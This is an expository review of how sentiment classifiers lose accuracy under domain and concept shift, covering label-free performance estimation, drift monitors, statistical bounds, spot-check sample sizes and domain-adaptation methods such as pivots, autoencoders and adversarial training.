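Self-labelling achieved a third of the gain from real labels for BERT and more than half for RoBERTa. The usual form of continued pretraining, which skips the first round of training on the old labels, drastically reduced performance. Agarwal and Nenkova initially suspected that they had too few reviews for this method, though they note that other researchers found little benefit even with millions of texts.

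Self-labelling cannot correct a mistake that the old model makes consistently. If the old model classifies "sick" as negative, it will mislabel enthusiastic new reviews that use the word, unless other words in those reviews outweigh it, and the new model will learn the error. The same problem arises when customers become stricter with their star ratings, because the old model still labels reviews by the old standard. Training on recent ratings is the direct remedy for both problems.

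Review sites can also obtain newly labelled reviews easily. A shop that moves into a new product category has to wait for customers to rate the new products, but one that keeps its existing range receives labelled reviews every day. Its main expense in retraining is computation, and it can check whether retraining is worthwhile by testing the old and retrained classifiers on the same recent reviews. Self-labelling is more useful for text without star ratings, such as patients' comments to a hospital, because someone would otherwise have to read and label each new example.

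## Can a fall in accuracy be detected without new labels?

A hospital that uses a classifier on patients' comments has no star ratings to check the classifier against. It can use the new comments, the classifier's outputs and the old labelled data to tell fairly reliably whether the wording has changed. It can also use them to estimate the classifier's current accuracy, but every such estimate depends on an assumption about the kind of shift, and the new comments cannot confirm that assumption.

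### Changed text and lost accuracy

Suppose a shop changes its review form so that every review begins by naming the courier. A new review reads "Came with SwiftPost. Excellent kettle, boils fast." A comparison of old and new text will show a large change. But the classifier labels the review correctly, because "SwiftPost" has no weight and "excellent" is still praise.

Accuracy can also fall because of concept shift, in which the text stays the same but its labels change, so comparing texts cannot reveal the fall. For example, customers who write "decent, does the job" might start giving three stars instead of four. If the shop counts three stars as negative, a classifier that learned to label these reviews positive now gets them wrong.

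Monitors that compare old and new data can raise false alarms and can also miss real falls in performance. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) criticises these monitors for raising alarms when a change does no harm. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) simulates a missed fall in a mental-health setting. Tests on the most important input features found no change, with every p-value well above 0.05. A monitor given the correct labels without delay raised an alarm soon after performance began to fall. When the labels arrived after a realistic delay of months or years, it never raised an alarm during the simulation.

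### Telling source from target

A common way to measure how far two collections of text differ is to train a second classifier that predicts where a text comes from. Developers take equal numbers of unlabelled source and target reviews, mark each with its origin, train the classifier on some of them and measure its error e on the rest. If the collections are alike, the classifier can only guess, and e is about 0.5. The proxy A-distance converts the error into a distance:

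2(1 − 2e)

The distance is 0 when the classifier guesses and 2 when it makes no mistakes. An error of 0.10 gives 1.6.

The formula follows from a definition in *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2009). The definition uses a family of classifiers, such as all those that add up word weights. Each classifier marks some share of the source texts and some share of the target texts, and the divergence between the domains is twice the largest gap between these shares for any classifier in the family. For example, a domain classifier with an error of 0.10 might mark 90% of the target reviews and 10% of the source reviews, a gap of 0.8, which gives a distance of 1.6. Training may not find the best classifier in the family, so the measured distance is a lower bound on the divergence.

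The domain classifier also provides a statistical test. If it assigns 540 of 1,000 held-out reviews to the right domain, z = (0.54 − 0.5)/√(0.25/1,000) = 2.5, a value that would rarely occur by chance, but the distance is only 0.16. With enough reviews, the test will detect changes too small to matter, so developers learn more from the size of the distance than from its significance.

### The Ben-David bound

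Ben-David and colleagues also prove a limit on the target error. Without a term that allows for limited sample sizes, it is

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S,T) + λ,

where ε_S(h) and ε_T(h) are the source and target errors of the sentiment classifier h, and d(S,T) is a divergence between the domains. The last term, λ, belongs to the single classifier h* that does best on both domains together, and is the sum of its source error and its target error. The divergence in this formula is a stricter version of the one above. It is twice the largest difference between source and target in how often any two classifiers of the family disagree.

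The proof compares h with h*. On the target, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. Their disagreement rate on the target exceeds their rate on the source by at most half the divergence. On the source, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Combining these limits gives the three terms of the bound.

The bound is too loose to predict an accuracy. With a source error of 10% and a distance of 1.6, it limits the target error to 90% plus λ. Even this limit is not guaranteed, because the measured distance may be smaller than the true divergence. Ben-David and colleagues tested the theory on Amazon reviews, with clothing as the target. They did not treat the results as numerical predictions because the distances for books and DVDs were so large. However, classifiers trained on more distant categories did make more errors on clothing, which is consistent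 with the theory.

Measuring λ requires target labels, and λ reflects changes that a comparison of texts can't detect. If customers become stricter but write the same comments, the divergence is zero. If a fifth of all reviews now deserve the opposite label, any classifier must get each of those reviews wrong in one of the two periods, so λ is at least 20%. A developer who can measure only the other terms would see no sign of a loss, though accuracy could have fallen by as much as 20 points.

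Ben-David and colleagues treat λ as negligible for Amazon reviews. They argue that one classifier should work for every product if it gives positive weights to all words of praise and negative weights to all words of complaint. This argument is reasonable for most words, but "lightweight" is an exception, and reviewers of different products may also award stars differently.

### Estimating the share of positive reviews

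If only the class shares have changed, a developer can correct for the change without any new labels. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, do this with the classifier's own error rates. Suppose that on held-out source reviews a classifier marks 90% of the positive reviews and 10% of the negative ones as positive. On the new reviews, it marks 58% as positive. If s is the true positive share, then

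0.9s + 0.1(1 − s) = 0.58,

so s = 0.48/0.8 = 0.60. Here the correction is only two points, but it grows when one class is rare. If 10% of the reviews were positive, the classifier would mark 18% as positive.

With more classes, there is one equation for each. Lipton and colleagues solve them together by inverting the confusion matrix, which records how often the classifier gives each label to reviews of each true class. The training data must include every class that occurs in the target data. With two classes, the classifier need only mark positive and negative reviews as positive at different rates. A weak classifier is therefore enough in principle, but it magnifies sampling error. In a sample of 1,000 new reviews, the 58% has a margin of error of about 3 points, and dividing by 0.8 raises it to about 4. If the two rates were 60% and 40%, the divisor would be 0.2 and the margin about 15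 points.

The method is older than its name. Moreo (2025), in *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction*, identifies it with "adjusted classify and count", which dates from 2008. After submitting their paper, Lipton and colleagues learned of a 1966 forerunner in epidemiology.

The estimated share also gives an estimate of accuracy, because label shift changes only the mix of classes, not the classifier's accuracy within each class. In this example, the classifier labels 90% of each class correctly, so its overall accuracy stays at 90% whatever the share.

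Concept shift makes both estimates wrong. Suppose 60% of the old reviews were positive, but customers have since become stricter. A fifth of the reviews that would have been positive now have the same words but a negative rating. The classifier receives the same texts and still marks 58% as positive, so the method still estimates a positive share of 60%. The true share is now 48%. If the classifier treats the affected reviews like other positive ones, its accuracy has fallen to about 80%, while the estimated accuracy remains 90%.

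New vocabulary causes a different mistake. If the positive share is still 60%, but the classifier recognises only 70% of the praise for a new product, it marks 46% of the reviews as positive and the method reports a positive share of 45%. The shop would wrongly conclude that customers are less happy, because the classifier does not know some of their words of praise. Recent refinements don't remove the problem. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) still assumes that the way people write within each class has not changed.

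### Predicting the drop from other domains

Another approach is to learn from observed cases how accuracy falls as domains become less similar. Elsahar and Gallé (2019), in *To Annotate or Not?*, collected reviews from 21 Amazon categories, Yelp and IMDb. They trained a BiLSTM sentiment classifier on each of the 23 domains and tested it on the other 22, which gives 506 transfers. For each transfer they calculated the actual drop in accuracy from source to target and several measures that need no target labels.

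They then fitted a straight line. Suppose a classifier has lost 4, 6 and 10 points on three labelled domains at distances of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9. The line through these points is drop = 20 × distance − 8, so for an unlabelled domain at a distance of 0.8 it predicts a loss of 8 points. (These numbers are invented.)

Elsahar and Gallé tried three kinds of measure:

- The domain-classifier measures use the proxy A-distance on half the usual scale, so an error of 0.10 gives 0.8. One version compares the texts themselves, and another compares the sentiment classifier's internal representations of them.
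- The confidence measures record how far the average confidence falls between source and target. Confidence is the probability that the classifier gives to the label it chooses.
- For reverse classification, the sentiment classifier labels the target reviews, and a new classifier learns from those labels. If the new classifier does badly on held-out source reviews, the labels were probably poor.

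The table shows the gap between the predicted and actual drops in accuracy, in percentage points. For the last column, Elsahar and Gallé started every source review with one tag and every target review with another, much like the courier's name in the earlier example.

| Basis of the prediction | Average error | Largest error | Average error with tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average drop on the labelled domains | 5.2 | 12.8 | 4.4 |
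| Reverse classification | 2.9 | 7.2 | 3.6 |
| Fall in calibrated confidence | 2.7 | 8.1 | 2.8 |
| Domain classifier, text | 2.5 | 8.2 | 4.4 |
| Domain classifier, internal representation | 2.2 | 4.6 | 4.6 |

Without the tags, all these measures helped to predict the drop, but changes in a classifier's reliance on particular words did not. Chance accounts for part of the remaining errors. Each test set had 1,000 reviews, so even a perfect prediction of the true drop would differ from the measured drop by about 1 point on average.

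The tags made both domain-classifier measures useless. A domain classifier could separate any two domains perfectly, so the distance was always at its maximum, regardless of accuracy. Comparing internal representations should have avoided this problem, since a sentiment classifier does not need to retain the tag, but it did so only in deeper networks. The tags hardly affected confidence, so it is the safer measure when the form of the text has changed.

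The main practical obstacle is that fitting the line requires labelled data from several domains besides the source, a requirement that *Characterizing and Measuring Linguistic Dataset Drift* also criticises. Elsahar and Gallé obtained acceptable errors with three such domains. The method also predicts only the source drop. In Koh and colleagues' experiment with clothing reviews, that drop was 0.2 points, although training on clothing reviews would have raised accuracy by 7.8 points.

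### Predicting accuracy from confidence

A classifier's average confidence is a reliable estimate of its accuracy only if the classifier is calibrated. A calibrated classifier is one that, for example, correctly classifies 80% of the reviews to which it gives a confidence of 80%. Neural networks are typically overconfident. Developers can correct this using labelled source reviews, but the correction often fails on a new domain.

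*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proposes average thresholded confidence, which estimates accuracy as the share of reviews whose confidence is above a threshold. It doesn't treat a confidence value as the probability that a label is correct. Suppose a classifier labels 880 of 1,000 held-out source reviews correctly. The developer ranks these reviews from most to least confident and sets the threshold just below the 880th, at 0.71 for instance, so that the share above it equals the accuracy. If the classifier then gives 81% of the target reviews a confidence above 0.71, the estimated accuracy is 81%. The reviews above the threshold need not be the ones that the classifier labels correctly, as only the totals have to match.

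Garg and colleagues tested the method on the Amazon part of the WILDS benchmark, with a DistilBERT model that predicts one to five stars. The method's accuracy estimates were off by 1.6 points on average, compared with 2.3 for the best alternative. Average confidence was off by 8.0 points before calibration on the source data and by 2.4 after.

This result is good, but the problem was easy, because Koh and colleagues found that accuracy in this benchmark was only 2.8 points lower for new reviewers than for familiar ones. Assuming no change would have been off by about that much. On CivilComments, a collection of online comments that the classifier marks as toxic or not, the thresholded estimates were off by about 7 points. When Garg and colleagues tested image classifiers on kinds of objects missing from the training data, the average error of the estimates ranged from about 7 to 18 points.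 A shift to new product categories may resemble that case more than a shift to new reviewers does.

They also used a simplified model to analyse when the method works. The model has two features, one that always indicates the right label and one that is a spurious cue. If the cue becomes less reliable, as when a successful director makes a bad film, the method still estimates the accuracy correctly. But it can overestimate it if the reliable feature becomes weaker on average, as might happen if reviewers began to express their opinions more mildly.

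### Why no method works for every shift

Garg and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, nobody can determine the target accuracy of an arbitrary classifier, even with complete knowledge of the labelled source and the target texts. Suppose two different labellings of the target reviews both fit everything the developer knows. A classifier that follows one labelling is perfect if that labelling is true and makes mistakes if the other is, and the developer cannot tell from the available data which is true. A developer can therefore estimate accuracy only under assumptions that determine the correct label distribution for each target text.

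Covariate shift and label shift are such assumptions, but they can lead to different conclusions from the same data. In an invented example, 80% of source reviews are positive, and the classifier marks 95% of the positive reviews and 25% of the negative reviews as positive. It therefore classifies 91% of source reviews correctly and marks 81% of them as positive. It marks only 60% of the new reviews as positive.

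If only the class shares have changed, the new positive share is 50% and the accuracy is 85%. If only the mix of texts has changed, and each prediction is as reliable as before, 94% of positive predictions and 79% of negative ones are right, so the accuracy is 88%. If concept shift is possible as well, any accuracy from 0% to 100% fits the data.

The estimates can still be useful, but a method's good record on some shifts is evidence only about similar shifts. A developer has to use other knowledge, such as knowing that the shop has changed the products it sells, to judge which kind of shift is likely.

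### Book reviews from 2005 to 2014

*Natural Attribute-based Shift Detection* reports a case in which signs of novelty and signs of confidence conflict. The study trained a small transformer to classify the sentiment of 24,000 Amazon book reviews from 2005. It then tested whether scores computed from this classifier could distinguish each later year's reviews from those of 2005. Each later year had 1,500 positive and 1,500 negative reviews, so label shift between those years could not affect the result.

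The distance score measures how far a review's internal representation lies from the average for each sentiment class, relative to the normal spread. The confidence score treats low confidence as a sign that a review is new. The table shows the percent chance that a random later review looks newer than a random review from 2005. Guessing would give 50.

| Year of the later reviews | Distance score | Confidence score |
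|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 51.5 | 49.6 |
| 2010 | 54.0 | 48.1 |
| 2012 | 63.3 | 45.7 |
| 2013 | 75.5 | 38.2 |
| 2014 | 76.8 | 38.9 |

The distance score hardly separates the years until 2012 and then improves quickly. A value of 76.8 is too low to identify individual reviews reliably, but it is more than enough to detect that a batch of thousands has changed. Reviews became shorter over these years, so the score may partly reflect length, which the study doesn't control for. Comparing reviews of equal length from different years would show how much of the change is not due to length.

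The confidence score fell below 50 because the classifier was more confident about later reviews than about those from 2005. The study counts this as a failure to detect the shift, but the higher confidence may have been justified, since Agarwal and Nenkova found that pretrained classifiers scored higher on later Amazon reviews. A shop that relied on the distance score might have raised an alarm about reviews its classifier classified well.

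### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

The broadest recent comparison is *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025), which tested ten ways of predicting performance on 29 datasets with 1,444 trained models. Most of the datasets contain images, but one is the Amazon part of WILDS. Yu and colleagues measured whether each method correctly ranks models by their accuracy on the target data, whereas Garg and colleagues measured how close an estimate comes to a given model's true accuracy. The two criteria produce very different results.

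| Method | Average error in points (Garg and colleagues) | Rank correlation with accuracy (Yu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Average thresholded confidence | 1.6 | 0.75 |
| Difference in confidence between source and target | 2.3 | −0.23 |
| Agreement between models | 17.9 | 0.81 |

In one version of the agreement method, Garg and colleagues estimate a model's error as the rate at which two copies of it disagree. Copies trained on the same data probably share many mistakes, which don't show up as disagreement, so the estimate is too low. The estimates can be far too low for every model and still rank the models correctly. A developer could therefore use agreement to choose between classifiers, but could not rely on it without correction to judge whether a classifier is still good enough.

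Of the nine methods that Yu and colleagues applied to the Amazon reviews, only agreement and thresholded confidence had a rank correlation above 0.7. Across all datasets, the methods did well on artificially corrupted images and much worse on many natural shifts. They did especially badly on three image datasets with strong spurious cues, where the correlation for thresholded confidence was between 0.05 and 0.39. Thresholded confidence works despite such cues in Garg and colleagues' simplified model, but these results make that less reassuring.

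Moreo proves that calibrating a classifier on the target, estimating the positive share and predicting accuracy are equivalent tasks, so a perfect solution to any one would solve the others. For example, suppose a classifier marks 58 of 100 reviews as positive and 42 as negative, and an accuracy predictor correctly predicts that 54 of the positive labels and 36 of the negative ones are right. The 6 reviews wrongly marked as negative must be positive, which makes 54 + 6 = 60 positive reviews in total. Methods that Moreo adapted from one task to another were often competitive with specialised ones. But the equivalence also means that a developer cannot avoid the impossibility result by switching to another of these tasks.

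Some newer methods use evidence from outside the classifier. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) argues that existing estimates become unreliable under shift because they rely entirely on the model whose accuracy is in doubt, and adds evidence from a large general-purpose model. For reviews, this could mean comparing the classifier's labels with those of a language model. The comparison would help most where the two models make different mistakes. Neither model could detect that customers had become stricter if the wording of their reviews stayed the same.

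Other work tries to build alarms that respond only to harmful shifts, meaning those that lower accuracy. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* proposes a monitor, D3M, and proves that it flags harmful shifts and tolerates harmless ones. Garg and colleagues' argument implies that any such proof must rest on assumptions about the shift. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) tests another alarm on artificial data. In some tests the true boundary between two classes rotates, which causes errors; in others the data points move along a fixed boundary, which does not. The alarm became stronger as accuracy fell, but it distinguished harmful from harmless changes only when the harmless ones were small.

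### How many labels a spot check needs

Labelling a random sample of target reviews gives a direct estimate of accuracy and requires no assumption about the shift. If p is the expected accuracy and m the desired margin of error, both as fractions, the number of labels needed for 95% confidence is

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m².

For an expected accuracy of 85% and a margin of 3 points, the formula gives 3.84 × 0.1275 / 0.0009, or about 545 reviews. It relies on an approximation that works well for samples of this size. Hoeffding's inequality, which Ben-David and colleagues use in their proofs, is a stricter alternative that holds for every accuracy and sample size. It gives n = ln(40) / (2m²).

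| Margin of error | Expected accuracy 85% | Least favourable case (50%) | Hoeffding's inequality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 196 | 385 | 738 |
| 3 points | 545 | 1,068 | 2,050 |
| 2 points | 1,225 | 2,401 | 4,612 |
| 1 point | 4,898 | 9,604 | 18,445 |

The total number of target reviews has almost no effect on the margin of error as long as it is much larger than the sample. Halving the margin requires four times as many labels.

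At an accuracy of 72%, which is typical of the Amazon benchmark, a random sample of about 500 labelled reviews would estimate accuracy with an average error of 1.6 points, the same as thresholded confidence achieved there. One person could label that sample in less than three hours, at 20 seconds per review. Label-free estimates are still useful to a developer who has hundreds of domains to check, or who wants a low-effort signal of when to label a sample. But because concept shift may not be visible in the text, developers should still do some spot checks even when nothing seems to have changed.

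A sample large enough to estimate overall accuracy can be too small to estimate accuracy on the rarer class. If 10% of comments are negative, a sample of 545 contains about 55 negative comments. If a hospital finds that its classifier recognised 80% of them, it knows the true figure only to within about 11 percentage points. The hospital can label more comments, but if it labels only those the classifier marked as negative, it will miss the negative comments that the classifier overlooked.

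Repeated checks also need a stricter threshold. If a hospital tests for a fall in accuracy every week and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm each time, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year with no change in accuracy is 1 − 0.95⁵², or 93%. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) therefore treats monitoring as one continuing test. This test limits the risk of a false alarm over the whole period and tries to detect a harmful shift as early as that limit allows.

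## Can unlabelled reviews from the new domain repair the classifier?

A hospital whose classifier no longer suits its patients' comments can pay people to label new ones and then retrain it. From 2006 onwards, researchers looked for a cheaper method, called domain adaptation, that needs only unlabelled text from the new domain. This text contains some information about sentiment because words of praise tend to occur together. If electronics reviewers who write "reliable" often write "excellent" too, then "reliable" is probably praise.

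Methods built on this idea raised accuracy by up to about 8 percentage points on the four Amazon domains from 2007. On tweets and on new reviewers, they often didn't help and sometimes made the classifiers worse. The classifiers in these experiments all predate 2025, so their accuracies are out of date, but the arguments about what can and cannot be learned from unlabelled text still apply.

### Structural correspondence learning

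The oldest of these methods, structural correspondence learning, relies on pivots, which are words such as "excellent" that are frequent in both domains and signal the same sentiment in each. It has four steps, for which Ziser and Reichart give the details of their own implementation:

1. Choose the pivots. These are words or pairs of adjacent words that occur at least ten times in each domain and that best predict the label in the source reviews. Ziser and Reichart used up to 1,000.
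2. For each pivot, train a small classifier to predict from the other words in a review whether the pivot occurs in it. The reviews come from both domains and need no labels, because the text itself contains the answer.
3. Put the weights of all these classifiers in a table, with a row for each ordinary word and a column for each pivot. Compress the columns into 50 to 150 new ones by singular value decomposition, which finds the few combinations of columns that preserve most of the table.
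4. Use the compressed table to compute new features for each review, add them to its word features, and train the sentiment classifier on the labelled source reviews.

*Projecting Embeddings for Domain Adaptation* illustrates the aim with "well-written", which is typical of book reviews, and "reliable", which is typical of electronics reviews. The two words may never occur in the same review, but both occur alongside "excellent". The table below shows how the algorithm aligns such words, using two pivots, four ordinary words and invented weights.

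| Word | Weight for predicting "excellent" | Weight for predicting "terrible" | Value after compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| well-written (books) | 1.2 | −0.8 | 0.5 |
| reliable (electronics) | 0.8 | −1.2 | 0.5 |
| boring (books) | −0.8 | 1.2 | −0.5 |
| leaking (kitchen) | −1.2 | 0.8 | −0.5 |

Singular value decomposition factors the weight table W into UDVᵀ. The columns of U give each word's position along the new directions, and D gives each direction's importance, here 2.83 and 0.57. Keeping only the more important direction preserves 96% of the squared weights (2.83² out of 2.83² + 0.57²) and gives the values in the last column. "Well-written" and "reliable" now have the same value.

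A review's new feature is the sum of these values over the words it contains. Suppose the sentiment classifier, trained on labelled book reviews, gives this feature a weight of 3. An electronics review whose only informative word is "reliable" then scores 3 × 0.5 = 1.5, which the logistic formula converts to an 82% chance of being positive. Without the new feature, the chance would be 50%, because "reliable" never occurred in the labelled reviews.

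The method therefore addresses unseen words, which are probably the main cause of word-count models' errors in a new domain, but it does little about words that change polarity. "Lightweight" has the same row in the table in every domain, and the classifier keeps the weight it learned for the word in the source. The algorithm can also choose a pivot that means something else in the target, because it uses only source labels to determine which words predict sentiment.

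### What the 46% reduction refers to

Blitzer, Dredze and Pereira report that their version of the algorithm reduced the relative error due to adaptation (the target drop, not the total error) by an average of 46% compared with a supervised baseline and 30% compared with the original algorithm.

Suppose a classifier trained on the target domain mislabels 18% of target reviews and one trained on the source domain mislabels 28%. The difference is 10 points of added error, and reducing it by 46% removes 4.6 points. The adapted classifier still mislabels 23.4% of target reviews, so total error falls by only 16%.

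Ziser and Reichart's own run of the algorithm produced a smaller gain. Average accuracy rose 1.2 points, from 73.1% without adaptation to 74.3%. That would be 46% of the added error only if the added error were below 3 points. Differences between the experiments may explain part of this. Ziser and Reichart tested on 2,000 reviews per target, compared with 400 in the 2007 study. Most of their unlabelled reviews were positive, whereas the 2007 study used equal numbers of positive and negative ones. They consider the unequal mix more realistic because balancing the reviews requires knowing their labels.

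### Denoising autoencoders

Glorot, Bordes and Bengio (2011), in *Domain Adaptation for Large-Scale Sentiment Classification*, removed the need to choose pivots by using a denoising autoencoder, a type of neural network. The network receives a review with some words deleted at random, compresses it into an internal code, and learns to reconstruct the complete review from that code. If x is the list of words in the original review, x̃ the damaged list, h the encoder and g the decoder, training minimises the difference between x and g(h(x̃)).

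The best results usually came from deleting each word with 80% probability. The network might have to restore "excellent" and "battery" from a review reduced to "reliable". It can do this only by learning which words occur together, so any word can serve as a pivot. Glorot and colleagues then converted the labelled source reviews into codes and trained an ordinary linear classifier on those codes.

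On the four-domain benchmark, a linear classifier's average error was 24.3% with raw word features and 16.7% with the autoencoder's codes. A competing method that groups words around pivots reached 21.3%. Training the autoencoder on all four domains worked better than training it on only the source and target. For every target, the adapted classifier trained on at least one source beat an unadapted classifier trained on the target itself. The target-trained classifier had only raw words, however, so this is not strictly a negative target drop. A fair comparison would give it the codes as well.

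Glorot and colleagues also tested 22 product types without changing the share of negative reviews, which ranged from 8% for music to 38% for software. The error fell from 14.5% to 11.5% with one layer of codes and to 10.9% with three. Negative reviews make up an average of 19% of each product type, so a program that called every review positive would have an error of about 19%. This makes low errors easier to reach than on the benchmark. The codes also helped when source and target were the same, though less than across domains.

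The theory of the time, a bound by Ben-David and colleagues, suggested that a good representation should make source and target hard to tell apart. The autoencoder's codes made them easier to tell apart, yet transfer improved. Glorot and colleagues suspected that the codes separate information about the product from information about the opinion. To test this, they trained classifiers that select only a few features, some to recognise the domain and others to recognise sentiment. The two groups of classifiers often selected the same features when trained on raw words, but much less often when trained on the codes. If a feature indicates only that a review is about a kitchen appliance, a sentiment classifier can ignore it.

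### Domain-adversarial training

*Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues, 2015) applies the bound more directly by training a network to make the domains indistinguishable. A feature extractor turns each review into a list of numbers. From these numbers, a sentiment classifier predicts the label and a domain classifier predicts whether the review comes from the source or the target.

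Their objective, with α as the weight of the domain part, is

E = L_sentiment − α (L_source + L_target).

L_sentiment is the sentiment classifier's average loss on labelled source reviews, where loss measures how wrong its probabilities are. L_source and L_target are the domain classifier's average losses on source and target reviews. Training adjusts the feature extractor and the sentiment classifier to make E small, and the domain classifier to make E large. The domain classifier therefore becomes as accurate as it can at telling the domains apart, while the feature extractor changes the features to make it fail.

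Neural networks learn by sending an error signal backwards from the output, which tells each weight in which direction to change. Ganin and colleagues place a gradient reversal layer between the feature extractor and the domain classifier. In the forward direction, it passes the features on unchanged. In the backward direction, it multiplies the signal by −1. The weights θ of the feature extractor therefore change by

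−μ (∂L_sentiment/∂θ − α ∂L_domain/∂θ),

where μ is the size of the step and L_domain is the domain classifier's loss. Suppose that one feature responds strongly to "countertop" and so reveals that a review is about a kitchen appliance. The ordinary signal would strengthen this feature, because it helps the domain classifier. The reversed signal weakens it, unless it also helps to predict sentiment in the source.

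The features became harder to assign to a domain, but accuracy on reviews barely changed. Over the twelve transfers between the four product domains, domain-adversarial training on raw words averages 76.3%, and the same network without the domain classifier averages 76.1%. On features from a faster version of the autoencoder, the averages are 81.3% and 80.3%. Ganin and colleagues describe the improvement on raw words as significant, but their test gives only an 87% probability that the method is better, and even a real gain of 0.2 percentage points may be too small to matter. Most of the gain in these experiments came from the autoencoder. Domain-adversarial training had much clearer success with images, for example in recognising house numbers after training on artificial ones.

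### Neural pivots, language models and continued pretraining

Ziser and Reichart combined pivots with autoencoders. Their network receives all the words of a review except the pivots, compresses them into a few hundred numbers, and predicts from these which pivots the review contains. It can use its limited capacity for words that matter for sentiment because, unlike an autoencoder, it doesn't have to reproduce words like "battery" or "countertop".

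A further version replaced the final layer's weights with word vectors learned beforehand from unlabelled reviews. Pivots with similar meanings, such as "great" and "excellent", then have similar weights, and reviews containing either receive similar representations. In one transfer from electronics to DVDs, the basic network correctly labelled a positive review containing "fantastic" but misjudged one containing "wonderful". The version with word vectors labelled both correctly.

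These networks ignore most of the word order. Pivot-based language models, the next development, read a review from left to right and predict at each position whether a pivot comes next and, if so, which one. The sentiment classifier takes the network's internal state after each word as input, so "not" can affect how the model represents the words after it. But the model can predict a pivot from earlier pivots, such as "excellent" from "great", and learn less than it should about words like "reliable". Developers also have to choose the pivots before training. Later transformer models learned to select them during training.

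Pretrained transformers made possible a simpler method called continued pretraining. Developers continue pretraining a network on unlabelled target reviews before they fine-tune it on labelled source reviews. The method resembles the denoising autoencoder, but its network takes word order into account and starts with a large vocabulary. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2021) note in *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* that earlier research found continued pretraining useful for biomedical and computer science papers. But Agarwal and Nenkova found that it lowered performance on newer Amazon reviews.

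### Comparing the methods on the same reviews

Ziser and Reichart tested several methods under the same conditions, with labelled reviews from one product domain and unlabelled text from both the source and target domains. The table shows average accuracy over the twelve transfers between product domains and the four from product reviews to blog sentences.

| Method | Other products | Blogs |
|---|---|---|
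| No adaptation | 73.1 | 65.2 |
| Structural correspondence learning | 74.3 | 70.5 |
| Denoising autoencoder (fast version) | 75.9 | 71.7 |
| Denoising autoencoder with domain-adversarial training | 76.1 | 71.6 |
| Neural pivot prediction | 77.0 | 71.8 |
| Neural pivot prediction with word vectors | 78.1 | 76.1 |

The last figure for blogs is the mean of the four published results. The paper gives 76.9 instead, so one of its numbers must be wrong.

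Each family of methods improved on the previous one for product reviews, and adaptation helped most where the domains were least alike. For transfers between books and DVDs or between electronics and kitchen appliances, the best method raised average accuracy from 78.4% to 81.8%. For transfers between these two groups, average accuracy rose from 70.4% to 76.3%. One would expect this pattern if the methods mainly supply missing vocabulary.

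A total gain of 5 points is modest for a decade's work. In the 2020 results mentioned earlier, replacing logistic regression with a BiLSTM added 6 points on similar data without any adaptation. Researchers who compare an adapted neural network with an unadapted word-count model may therefore credit adaptation with gains that come from the network.

The gain also depends on what the classifier is used for. Compared with the autoencoder, the best method labelled about 865 more of the 12,000 positive test reviews correctly, but about 344 fewer of the 12,000 negative ones. Ziser and Reichart point out that the unlabelled reviews were mostly positive, with average ratings of 4.0 to 4.3 stars, and suggest that their model learns better from such data. A shop looking for complaints would do better with the autoencoder, even though the best method's overall accuracy is 2 points higher.

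### From product reviews to tweets

*Projecting Embeddings for Domain Adaptation* tested whether this progress holds for the larger shift from product reviews to tweets. The table shows averages of the paper's published results, and the tweet averages cover two collections. The tweet scores are macro-F1 because 70% to 75% of the tweets are positive.

| Method | Other products (accuracy) | Tweets (macro-F1) |
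|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 73.1 | 59.0 |
| Denoising autoencoder (fast version) | 75.9 | 49.9 |
| Neural pivot prediction with word vectors | 78.1 | 59.4 |
| Projected word vectors | 74.5 | 65.4 |

The autoencoder raised scores by almost 3 points on products but lowered them by 9 on tweets. For a classifier trained on DVD reviews, it lowered the score on the 2013 tweets from 61.5 to 45.3. The pivot method made no difference on average. A company that used the product benchmark to choose a method for tweets would have gained nothing or made its classifier worse, and it wouldn't have noticed without labelled tweets.

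The study attributes such failures to lost information, since these methods reduce the influence of words specific to one domain. Its own method keeps separate word vectors for each domain. It learns to project both sets into a common space, using 20,000 frequent words as fixed points, while training the sentiment classifier on the projected source words. This worked best for tweets but was worse than the pivot method on products, so no method in the study was best for both. The comparison somewhat favours the study's own method, because its Twitter vectors came from a separate collection of nearly 8 million words of tweets.

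### Why matching the domains can force errors

A method that makes two domains look alike can match the wrong reviews. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) proves this with an example in which each text is a single number. Source texts are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and those above −½ are positive. Target texts are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and those below 1½ are positive. A classifier that labels everything between −½ and 1½ positive makes no mistakes in either domain.

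Adding 1 to every source number and subtracting 1 from every target number makes both domains fill the range from 0 to 1 evenly, so no domain classifier can tell them apart. But the positive texts are now above ½ in the source and below ½ in the target, so a classifier that labels every source text correctly gets every target text wrong. In the Ben-David bound, the divergence has fallen to zero, while λ, the lowest combined error any classifier can achieve, has risen from 0 to 1. A developer who can measure only the source error and the divergence would think adaptation had succeeded perfectly.

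Domain-adversarial training could match praise for books with complaints about kitchen appliances, giving "gripping" and "leaking" similar representations. The objective doesn't rule this out because it contains no target labels. Pivots offer some protection because they tie "leaking" to words such as "terrible".

The danger is greater when the share of negative reviews differs between domains, because errors then become unavoidable. If the features have exactly the same distribution in both domains, any classifier that uses them must label the same share of reviews negative in both. In Glorot and colleagues' data, 8.3% of music reviews and 37.8% of software reviews are negative. A classifier that labels 8.3% of reviews negative must be wrong about at least 29% of software reviews, and one that labels 37.8% negative must be wrong about at least 29% of music reviews. For any share in between,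 the classifier makes errors in both domains, and the two error rates still add up to at least 29 percentage points.

Zhao and colleagues prove a more general result that also covers features which match only partly:

ε_S + ε_T ≥ ½ [d(Y_S, Y_T) − d(Z_S, Z_T)]².

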